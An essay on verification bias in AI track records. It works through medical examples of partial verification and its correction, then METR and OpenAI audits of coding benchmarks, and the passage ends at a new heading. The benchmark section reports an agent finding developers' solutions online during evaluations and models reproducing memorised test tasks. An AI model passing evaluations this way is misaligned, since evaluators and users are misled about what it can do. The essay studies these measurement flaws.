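# Verification bias: what an AI system's record of checked successes leaves out

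## What does a track record of checked outputs leave out?

Verification bias is an error in an estimate of accuracy that arises when the checked cases differ systematically from the unchecked ones. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often give the definitive procedure to only some of the patients who take a test, and do not choose those patients at random. Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. The same error can enter any record of past performance, including that of an AI system that answers questions, writes software or proves theorems.

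People judge an AI system largely by its track record, which is the share of its checked outputs that were correct, and they treat a good record as a reason to trust further outputs. The record includes only outputs that someone was able and willing to check. If a system answers a million questions and people check ten thousand of the answers, the other 990,000 don't affect the record, whether they are right or wrong. This does no harm if the checked answers resemble the rest. But the outputs that are hardest to check may also be the most likely to be wrong, and then the record overstates how far people should trust the system on them.

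### Why people rely on past accuracy

An author's track record matters mainly to people who cannot follow the argument from beginning to end. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) discusses this situation for computer simulations. It calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot both access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Someone with a printout of every step of a long computation, for example, could still lack the time to check it. The paper proposes computational reliabilism, the view that a person may justifiably believe a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one whose results are true most of the time. A history of successes and failures is one of the paper's four sources of evidence for reliability, along with formal verification and validation, agreement among different models, and expert knowledge.

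Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a layperson who cannot assess two experts' reasoning might still decide which of them to believe, and suggests that past track records may be the best evidence available. Goldman argues that laypeople can check some answers in a field they do not know, because they can assess some statements later that they cannot assess now. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the right repair can see afterwards that the car runs. If an expert keeps getting such answers right in advance, the layperson can infer that the expert has some way of knowing that laypeople lack.

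Goldman's solution works only for answers that a layperson can eventually check. Under his scheme, an expert's record consists of predictions whose outcomes became known and repairs whose effects people could see. A wrong answer to a question that never becomes checkable does not hurt that record.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that users should defer strongly to AI systems by default, but withhold or revisit that deference under certain conditions, such as when a question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. Lange thinks the "track-record argument", which he takes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, goes too far for AI systems. According to that argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict outright, because mixing in your own weaker judgment can only lower your accuracy. One of Lange's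 objections is that an impressive record, combined with reasoning that users cannot inspect, may lead them to think a system infallible.

That condition concerns the assumption behind the whole inference. Durán and Formanek illustrate reliability with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good cup tomorrow. Their general principle is that a process reliable in one situation is very likely, other things being equal, to be reliable in a similar situation. Tomorrow's cup is much like today's, but it is much less clear that an answer nobody can check is similar to the answers people did check. Durán (2025) later adds in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, "not merely a matter of track record". A track record is good evidence of that propensity over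 the range from which the checked cases came. Applying it beyond that range requires assuming that the next case resembles the checked ones in whatever respects affect accuracy.

### Hard to produce, hard to understand, hard to check

*STARD 2015*, a set of reporting guidelines for studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015). It uses "gold standard" only for a reference standard that makes no errors. Applied to an AI system, the reference standard is the best available way to establish whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a careful reading by specialists. Coverage is the share of outputs of a given kind that people checked against the reference standard. Checkability is how fully people can establish whether an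 output is correct, and how much effort that takes.

The difficulty of checking an output often differs from the difficulty of producing it, though the two are easily confused. Wei gives examples in each direction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

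An output can be easy to understand and still hard to check, as the diet is. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change, as an example of a problem whose answer is easy to check even when the method behind it may be obscure. Courses teach methods of solving them without justifying the methods, but this does not matter much, because a student can substitute the proposed solution into the equation and see whether it holds. A long argument in plain language can be hard to check even though each line is clear, because there are too many lines for anyone to go through with care.

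Checkability also depends on who is checking, when, and with what tools. Wei notes that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key, for example, makes a competition math problem trivial to mark but no easier to solve. The outputs that are hard to check also don't form one natural group. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For a track record, it is especially important whether an output went unchecked because checking it was too expensive, in which case more money would bring it into the record, or because no one currently has a way to check it.

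Confusing how hard an output is to produce with how hard it is to check can make a system's successes look like evidence of great general ability. A system that factors enormous numbers has done something very hard, but each of those successes was easy to check. They give little direct evidence about the system's advice on diets, which is easy to produce and hard to check. Cook observes that where checking is far easier than generating, it is acceptable for an AI solution to be unreliable, since the user can test each solution and discard the bad ones. People therefore have the least need of a track record for outputs that are easy to check, which are also the outputs for which a record is easiest to compile.

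### The accuracy identity

Suppose that every output is either correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone can find out which, and that the reference standard makes no mistakes. The correct outputs then divide into those that people checked and those that they did not. Counting both groups as shares of the total gives an identity:

**true accuracy = coverage × accuracy of the checked + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the unchecked**

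This is the law of total probability, and it holds however people chose which outputs to check. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the same decomposition for surveys and other data in which some outcomes are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes it as "a simple but powerful anatomy of the selection problem". A complete record supplies coverage and the accuracy of the checked. It does not supply the accuracy of the unchecked, and as Manski stresses, data collection by itself reveals nothing about that number. Anyone who wants it has to bring in an assumption from elsewhere. (A record published as a bare percentage does not even supply coverage.)

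Subtracting the true accuracy from the accuracy of the checked gives the size of the verification bias:

**bias = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy of the checked − accuracy of the unchecked)**

Verification bias is small if people check nearly all of the outputs, or if the checked and unchecked outputs are about equally accurate. It is large when people check few of the outputs and the two groups differ widely in accuracy.

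### A worked example

Consider a system that gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 are easy to check, and 98% of them are correct. Another 300 need an expert to check them, and 85% of those are correct. Nobody can check the last 100, and half of those are correct. People check all the first 600, and experts check 100 of the next 300. To keep things simple, suppose the experts choose their 100 without regard to whether the answers are right, so 85 of those answers are correct.

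| Kind of answer | Answers | Correct in fact | Checked | Correct among the checked | Correct among the unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | 600 | 588 (98%) | 600 | 588 of 600 | none unchecked |
| Needs an expert | 300 | 255 (85%) | 100 | 85 of 100 | 170 of 200 |
| Nobody can check | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0 | none checked | 50 of 100 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 893 (89.3%) | 700 | 673 of 700 (96.1%) | 220 of 300 (73.3%) |

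The track record is 96.1% and the true accuracy is 89.3%, which matches the identity (0.7 × 96.1% + 0.3 × 73.3% = 89.3%). The gap of 6.8 percentage points comes entirely from which answers people checked, since no checker made an error and nobody concealed a failure.

The 6.8-point gap is the error in the system's average, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer usually wants to know about answers of that kind. The record is too high by almost 23 points for the unchecked answers as a group, and by 46 points for the answers that nobody can check. The overall coverage of 70% is a poor guide to these errors because it averages coverage of 100% for answers that are easy to check, a third for those that need an expert, and zero for the rest.

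A longer record would not remove the bias. If the system gave 10,000 answers in the same proportions and people checked them in the same way, the record would be 6,730 correct out of 7,000, which is still 96.1%. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 1.4 points to about 0.5, so the figure would look more trustworthy but would still be 6.8 points too high. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample becomes. Quoting 96.1% as the accuracy of the whole system is a mistake of the second kind, because the figure measures accuracy only on the answers that people checked.

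The example may understate the problem, because experts with limited time may well pick the easier cases to check. Suppose that 95 of the 100 answers they checked were correct, while 255 of all 300 answers in that group were still correct. The record would rise to 683 out of 700, or 97.6%, even though the system had not changed.

### When the bias vanishes or reverses

Low coverage does not by itself bias the record. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on all three kinds of answer, and people check the same 700 as before. They find 630 correct, or 90%, which matches the true rate of 900 out of 1,000. But the record would look the same if the 300 unchecked answers were much worse.

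The bias can also make a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose the system is right on 85% of the answers that are easy to check, 95% of those that need an expert and 98% of those that nobody can check. It then gives 510 + 285 + 98 = 893 correct answers, as many as in the first example. But only 510 + 95 = 605 of the 700 checked answers are correct, or 86.4%, compared with 96% of the unchecked ones. The record therefore understates the system's overall accuracy of 89.3% by almost three points.

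If people check only the outputs that look suspicious, their record will contain a higher share of errors than the system's outputs as a whole. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* describes a related case in medicine. When laboratories confirm diagnoses only for the thyroid lumps that surgeons remove, most harmless lumps are never counted, so the resulting figures may understate how often a negative test result is correct.

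Still, there is reason to expect the record of current AI systems to be too favourable. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because this kind of training consists of many attempts that must each be scored. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that on tasks without such a check, developers must rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that skill learned elsewhere generalizes. If they are right, easy checking tends to make a system more accurate on a task and also makes its answers more likely to enter the record.

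## How did medical researchers find and correct the same bias?

Medical researchers encountered verification bias because doctors use many tests to spare patients a more invasive procedure. A blood test or a scan is quick and fairly safe, while the procedure that settles the diagnosis may require surgery or a tube threaded into an artery. Doctors therefore tend to reserve that procedure for patients whose first test was positive. As a result, they learn much more about how often positive results are right than about how often negative results are wrong.

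In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described how this practice distorts studies of diagnostic tests. Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) traces the name "work-up bias" to them and "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Begg and Greenes also worked out a correction that takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and researchers still use it.

### Why some patients never get the definitive check

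Cost is only one reason a test result may go unchecked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of scans that look for distant spread of cancer of the oesophagus. If the scan shows a bright spot, doctors can take tissue from it and examine it under a microscope, but otherwise they do not know where to put the needle. A check can also be unethical. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, is still the best method for detecting a clot in the lungs, but it is risky enough that doctors now consider it wrong to perform it on patients who very probably have no clot. In a study of prostate screening, 145 of 1,000 men met the criteria for an ultrasound examination with a biopsy, but 54 of the 145 never had one, for reasons that remain unknown.

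Whether a researcher can repair the resulting figures depends on which of these reasons was at work, and on whether anyone wrote it down.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Studies of medical tests usually report sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of patients without the illness who test negative. A patient who has received a result wants to know its predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who are ill, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative result who are well.

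Partial verification usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right of the abdomen is a sign of appendicitis in children. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix found during surgery, so all 1,366 children had had their appendix removed. The pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific, meaning that 96% of the children with appendicitis had it and so did 95% of those without. These figures make the symptom look useless, but surgeons seldom operate on a child who lacks it, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

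Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 200 test positive. Doctors then check 180 of those 200, but only 80 of the 800 who test negative.

| | Checked and ill | Checked and well | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 144 | 36 | 20 | 200 |
| Test negative | 4 | 76 | 720 | 800 |

If a researcher drops the 740 unchecked patients, 148 ill patients and 112 well patients remain. Of the ill patients, 144 tested positive, a sensitivity of 97.3%. Of the well patients, 76 tested negative, a specificity of 67.9%. The test therefore appears to miss very few ill patients but to give many false positives.

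Both impressions are wrong if the checked patients are typical of others with the same result. Doctors checked only a tenth of the patients who tested negative, so the count leaves out about nine-tenths of the ill patients whom the test missed and about nine-tenths of the well patients whom it correctly cleared.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes fill in the missing diagnoses by assuming that, among patients with the same test result, those whom doctors checked are as likely to be ill as those they did not check. This is a form of the assumption statisticians call missing at random, which is that among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case was checked is unrelated to what checking it would reveal. Here the only recorded feature is the test result.

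Of the 180 checked positives, 144 (80%) were ill. Applying that rate to all 200 positives gives 160 ill and 40 well. Of the 80 checked negatives, 4 (5%) were ill, and applying that rate to all 800 negatives gives 40 ill and 760 well.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 160 (144 found, 16 inferred) | 40 (36 found, 4 inferred) | 200 |
| Test negative | 40 (4 found, 36 inferred) | 760 (76 found, 684 inferred) | 800 |
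| All patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is now 160 out of 200, or 80%, and specificity is 760 out of 800, or 95%. The test misses a fifth of the ill patients and raises few false alarms, which is nearly the opposite of how it first appeared.

Alonzo derives the same result from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of illness given a test result into the probability of the result given illness:

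**sensitivity = (P(ill | positive) × P(positive)) ÷ (P(ill | positive) × P(positive) + P(ill | negative) × P(negative))**

Here P(ill | positive) means the share of patients with a positive test who are ill. With the numbers above, sensitivity is (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), which is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. The naive calculation goes wrong because it takes the share of patients who test positive from the checked patients alone, where it is 180 out of 260, or 69%. Every patient took the test, so researchers can count that share across all patients, where it is 20%.

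### A few patients can decide the result

In this example each checked negative stands for ten patients, so one diagnosis can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If doctors had found three ill patients among the 80 checked negatives instead of four, the corrected sensitivity would be 84.2%. With five it would be 76.2%, and with none it would be 100%. The uncorrected sensitivity changes much less, from 98.0% with three ill patients to 96.6% with five. Chance alone could change the corrected sensitivity by much more than one diagnosis does. A 95% confidence interval for a rate of 4 in 80 runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, which corresponds to corrected sensitivities between roughly 94% and 62%.

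Cronin and Vickers measured this instability by simulation in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). They created 5,000 imaginary patients, a tenth of them ill, and a test that gives each patient a score. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. A worthless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1; this test's true AUC was 0.75. Cronin and Vickers then hid most of the diagnoses, keeping them more often for patients with high scores, and applied the correction to the remaining data.

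With a tenth of the patients checked, five runs on the same imaginary patients gave corrected values ranging from 0.550, which would make the test look nearly worthless, to 0.852, which would make it look good. Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected values averaged 0.758, very close to the true value, so the method removed the bias on average. But the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, which is about the uncertainty of a fully checked study of only 100 patients. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value just 77% of the time.

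Checking more patients did not help unless the checks reached people with low scores. Cronin and Vickers tried a version in which 60% of patients got the definitive check but almost none of the lowest-scoring 30% did, and the results again ranged widely, from 0.552 to 0.819. When they checked only 10% of patients but spread the checks more evenly, the results ranged from 0.677 to 0.820.

They found the same weakness in published work. A 2004 study of self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Doctors had checked 122 of the 435 women and found no false negatives. One would have lowered the figure to 70%. A study of heart scans had a much more stable estimate, a corrected sensitivity of 65%, because it had found 32 false negatives. Changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the estimate by about three points.

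### Corrections in practice

In heart disease, correcting for verification bias has often lowered estimates of sensitivity. *Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology* (2013) reported on an analysis of 21 studies with 49,006 patients, in which adjusting for who went on to further investigation significantly lowered the sensitivity of exercise testing and raised its specificity. Some reviewers avoid the problem by leaving out the affected studies. *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease*, a review of scans of blood flow in the heart, did this and reported a sensitivity of 83% for one common type of scan, compared with 88% in an earlier review that had included such studies. The two reviews also differ in other ways, so verification bias may not explain the whole gap.

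A much larger drop in sensitivity should arouse suspicion. Alonzo applies the Begg–Greenes method to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors followed up 62.5% of the positive scans with angiography but only 6.9% of the negative ones. After correction, sensitivity falls from 74.1% to 24.0% and specificity rises from 65.0% to 94.4%. The uncorrected figures cannot both be right, because no distribution of disease among the 409 patients who didn't have angiography would produce them. But the corrected sensitivity is also hard to believe. Only 28 patients with negative scans had angiography, and 15 of them had significant coronary disease. The correction assumes the same rate among the 379 patients with negative scans who never had angiography, which would mean that about 203 of them had the disease. More likely, doctors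 sent those 28 for angiography because something other than the scan worried them.

In the invented example, this can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. Suppose that 32 of the 40 ill patients among the 800 negatives belong to a group of 160 who have some other warning sign, and that the other 8 are among the remaining 640. Doctors check 80 patients, all from the group with the warning sign, and find 16 of them ill. The Begg–Greenes method applies that 20% rate to all 800 negatives, which gives 160 missed cases when there are really 40. The corrected sensitivity is then 50%, compared with a true value of 80% and an uncorrected estimate of about 90%.

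Something similar may have happened in a study of needle cytology, in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a fine needle to examine under a microscope. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) analysed 1,820 tumours from a French cancer centre. The reference standard was histology, the examination of a tissue sample. Patients had histology if the physical examination, imaging or cytology looked suspicious, and most of the others had 18 months of follow-up by imaging. Treating both kinds of check as equivalent gave a sensitivity of 97%. Taking histology as the only valid check and applying the Begg–Greenes correction lowered it to 86%.

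The correction assumes that 109 of the 632 lumps with negative cytology and no histology were cancers. At that rate, there should have been about 82 cancers among the 472 of those lumps that had follow-up, but follow-up revealed only one. Follow-up is a weaker check than histology, but it seems unlikely to have missed the other 81. If the follow-up results are right, and the correction applies only to the 160 lumps lost to follow-up, the sensitivity is about 94%. El Chamieh and colleagues also tried a more flexible method that used the patient's age, tumour size and imaging grade. It gave 87%, so those measurements did not account for the discrepancy. The standard correction does lower the sensitivity from 97% to 86%, but the true figure may well lie in between.

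The opposite problem arises when doctors check very few negatives. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, re-analysed a prostate cancer study in which 403 men took three screening tests each and had a biopsy if any test was positive. Correction raised the specificity of all three tests and left sensitivity about the same. But of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, which he was given because a computer program had flagged something on his scan. The Begg–Greenes calculation used his result to estimate the results of the other 220. Without his biopsy, the method would have had nothing to extrapolate from. Day and colleagues therefore repeat the advice to give the reference standard to a randomly selected share of the patients who test negative.

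Later methods make better use of the data but have the same limits. Multiple imputation fills in each missing diagnosis several times, using all the known data about the patient, and the spread among the completed datasets shows how uncertain the guesses are. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, proposed two methods that draw new samples from the checked patients, giving more weight to the kinds of patient whom doctors seldom check. In the invented example, a checked negative would count ten times and a checked positive about 1.1 times. In simulations, the new methods were more accurate than an earlier resampling method and about as good as the established ones, but they still assume that diagnoses are missing at random. One of the paper's two real datasets covers 900 patients who had a test that shines light through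 the breast to look for cancer, and 90.2% of them never had the definitive check.

### Unequal and circular checks

To fill in missing results, researchers often check the otherwise unverified patients against a weaker reference standard. This practice, called differential verification, introduces its own bias if researchers then treat all the checks as equally reliable.

UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, discusses a study of ultrasound for intussusception, a condition in which one part of a young child's intestine slides into the next. All 44 children with a positive scan had a contrast enema, which shows the bowel directly. Doctors observed 86 of the 107 children with a negative scan instead of giving them an enema, and all 86 recovered. The study reported a sensitivity of 93%. But intussusception sometimes resolves without treatment,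 and in those cases the scan is counted as correct whatever it shows, because an enema confirms a positive result and recovery is taken to confirm a negative one. If 9 of the 86 children had had the condition and recovered on their own, the sensitivity measured against the enema would be 76%, and the negative predictive value would fall from 97% to 89%.

The 9 children are hypothetical, but a study of elbow injuries has real figures. Doctors asked patients to straighten the injured arm fully, on the theory that anyone who could do so had no fracture. Kohn and colleagues report that all 647 adults who could not straighten the arm had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, and 2 of them had fractures (3.4%). The other 253 had only a later follow-up, which found 3 problems (1.2%). When de Groot and colleagues re-analysed the study using X-rays alone, the negative predictive value dropped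 below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test. That calculation assumes that the 58 patients were typical of everyone who could straighten the arm. If doctors had chosen the ones who looked worse, it would exaggerate the drop.

The second-best check is sometimes at least as good for the purpose. De Groot and colleagues point out that a microscope will reveal even slight inflammation in an appendix, whereas waiting shows whether the patient recovers without surgery, which arguably matters more. Because the two checks define appendicitis differently, De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each reference standard, so that readers can see what each figure measures.

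Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis it is checked against. Doctors commonly diagnose acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, when a patient has at least two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of the enzymes amylase or lipase. Researchers have used that definition to judge how well amylase and lipase tests detect pancreatitis. As the UCSF chapter observes, a test is likely to look good if a positive result is part of the disease's definition. The circularity can be less obvious. If the reference standard is the verdict of an expert panel that has seen the test result, the result may sway the verdict.

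Keeping the check separate from the test prevents this circularity, but it does not make the check accurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of research on inflammation at the root of a tooth, gives the example of a three-dimensional scan read by someone who has not seen the ordinary dental X-ray. The reading is independent, but such scans miss about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples reveal. The problem is worse when the test and the check tend to fail on the same patients. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 people with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a true sensitivity of 37%. The traditional laboratory culture detected only 8, and the genetic test was positive for 5 of those 8. A researcher who trusted the culture would have put the genetic test's sensitivity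 at 62.5%.

### How far the comparison with AI records goes

An AI system's track record is a kind of predictive value, because it starts from the answers given, so the best-known effect of partial verification, inflated sensitivity, does not carry over to it directly. Predictive values can stay accurate even when checking is very uneven. In the first invented example, the positive predictive value is 80% both among the checked patients (144 out of 180) and in the completed table (160 out of 200). The negative predictive value is 95% in both. (These values equal the corrected sensitivity and specificity only because the example has as many ill patients as positive results.) Low coverage does not distort the predictive values here because the doctors chose whom to check based only on the test result.

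If people check an AI system's answers at a rate that depends only on what the answer is, the record for each kind of answer will be accurate, apart from chance error. The record becomes biased when the rate also depends on something else linked to correctness, such as how hard the question is.

A single accuracy figure for all answers is more easily biased. In the example, 220 of the 260 checked results were correct, or 84.6%, whereas the completed table has 920 correct out of 1,000, or 92%. Both predictive values are unbiased, but the combined figure is too low because the doctors checked a much larger share of the positives, which are less often right. The remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of answer and weight its accuracy by how often the system gives that answer: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 95% = 92%.

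The direction of the error may also differ between the two fields. Doctors are more likely to check patients they suspect are ill, which can make the negative predictive value too low, as with the thyroid lumps that surgeons remove. The UCSF chapter gives the example of a newborn who does not look very jaundiced but has a blood test anyway, because an earlier test showed antibodies that destroy red blood cells. The positive predictive value can be too high if doctors skip the definitive procedure because they doubt a positive result, or too low if they skip it because the patient is plainly ill. AI records may overstate how often the system is right, if the outputs that are easiest to check are also the most likely to be correct.

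The standard correction is therefore of little use for an AI record in its basic form. It takes the predictive values among the checked patients as given and uses them to repair sensitivity and specificity, so it leaves the predictive values exactly where they were. To repair a record that difficulty has distorted, someone must have recorded how difficult each question was, or something closely related to it, and checked some answers at every level. De Groot and colleagues likewise urge researchers to collect as much information as they can about whatever might influence who gets the reference standard. (The medical case does apply directly when an AI system's job is to find things, such as flaws in a program, and the question is what share of them it finds. That share is a sensitivity.)

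The comparison also has a limit. Doctors could give the definitive check to a small random sample of the patients who test negative, as Day and colleagues recommend, but random sampling would not help with AI outputs that nobody can check.

Even when medical researchers cannot correct a bias, they can work out its likely direction before judging a flawed study. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study of whether X-rays can reveal a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's final diagnosis, and the neurosurgeons had used the X-rays in reaching it, so the bias should have made the X-rays look more accurate than they were. Their sensitivity was still inadequate, and Kohn and colleagues conclude that a normal X-ray cannot rule out a fault. By the same reasoning, if people have mostly checked an AI system's easiest answers and its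 record is still poor, they have good reason to distrust its harder ones.

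## How do AI systems' records come to omit the outputs hardest to check?

Doctors usually choose which patients get the definitive test after seeing the first test result. With AI systems, much of the selection happens before there is any output, when people choose the system's tasks. People then decide which outputs to examine closely, how to examine them, and which results to publish.

These decisions can leave a check missing or weak. A check is missing if nobody compared the output with a reference standard, and weak if someone judged the output by a method that is often wrong. Missing checks lower coverage, while weak checks can make coverage look complete but fill the record with mistaken verdicts.

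### Tasks that a program can grade

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people compare AI systems. Its makers have good reason to prefer tasks that a program can grade, because they can then test every new system quickly and cheaply. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Software fits well because many projects come with tests, short programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. The quality of a user manual is hard to test this way.

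METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 examined how much these tests miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself) built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent could not see the tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions in full and found none that the projects could adopt without substantial further work.

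Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. One had an incorrect main function despite passing the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four usable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

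The 15 reviews are evidence that the tests were a weak check. The tests covered every submission but measured only part of what the projects required. METR also found that in several runs the agent had located the developers' own solution online. METR excluded those runs after reading them, but a program that used only test results would have counted any that passed as successes.

METR also had to leave out tasks for which developers hadn't written tests, because it was comparing tests with human review. It notes that the tasks it used may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work. If so, the agent might do worse on the tasks left out, but the study has no data on them. METR warns that it used a basic agent with little effort to improve its performance, and that both projects are mature and have very high standards. Projects with looser standards might have accepted some of the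 same code.

### Code that passed the tests but not the reviewers

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with a control group. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, in which a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's code, and these four judged whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

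The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower than the test score before the adjustment and 24 points lower after it.

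Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR also applied a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were very similar, so fussiness over final details does not explain the whole gap.

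METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. It found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence was much weaker when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. None of the models is recent as of late 2026, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about current systems.

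The study was itself only partly verified. Of the 296 changes that maintainers reviewed, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any other change that failed. The 31 failed changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly failed an acceptable change on only one of them. With so small a sample, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%. This uncertainty affects the models' overall scores, but not the finding about changes that passed, since maintainers reviewed those directly.

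### Tests that reject correct answers

A weak check can also make a system look worse than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark.

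Most of these faults penalised correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the description left open. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing program use certain labels in the code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

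The same audit also found an error that favoured the systems. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so it must have seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the description didn't state.

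The audit need not conflict with METR's finding that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one problem in 27. OpenAI counted a problem as faulty if its tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the particular change that had failed. If a model writes bad code, faulty tests can still be right to reject it. OpenAI also audited problems that a model often failed, so it mainly found overly strict tests, while METR looked mostly at changes that had passed, so it mainly found overly lenient ones.

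A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, 34.1% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of all the tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests would let an incomplete solution pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which leaves about 70% sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a tenth of the tasks despite some fault in them. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged, so more faults may remain.

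The combined effect of strict and lenient errors depends on how good the system is:

**recorded accuracy = true accuracy × share of correct outputs accepted + (1 − true accuracy) × share of incorrect outputs accepted**

Suppose a test accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. A system that is right 90% of the time gets a recorded accuracy of 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). If it is right half the time, the test's errors cancel and the recorded accuracy is 50%. If it is right 20% of the time, the recorded accuracy is 32%. The test therefore understates accuracy on tasks the system does well and overstates it on tasks the system does badly. If the system does badly on the tasks that are hardest to check, a weak check will tend to hide how poor its results are.

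### Reviewers who check what they already understand

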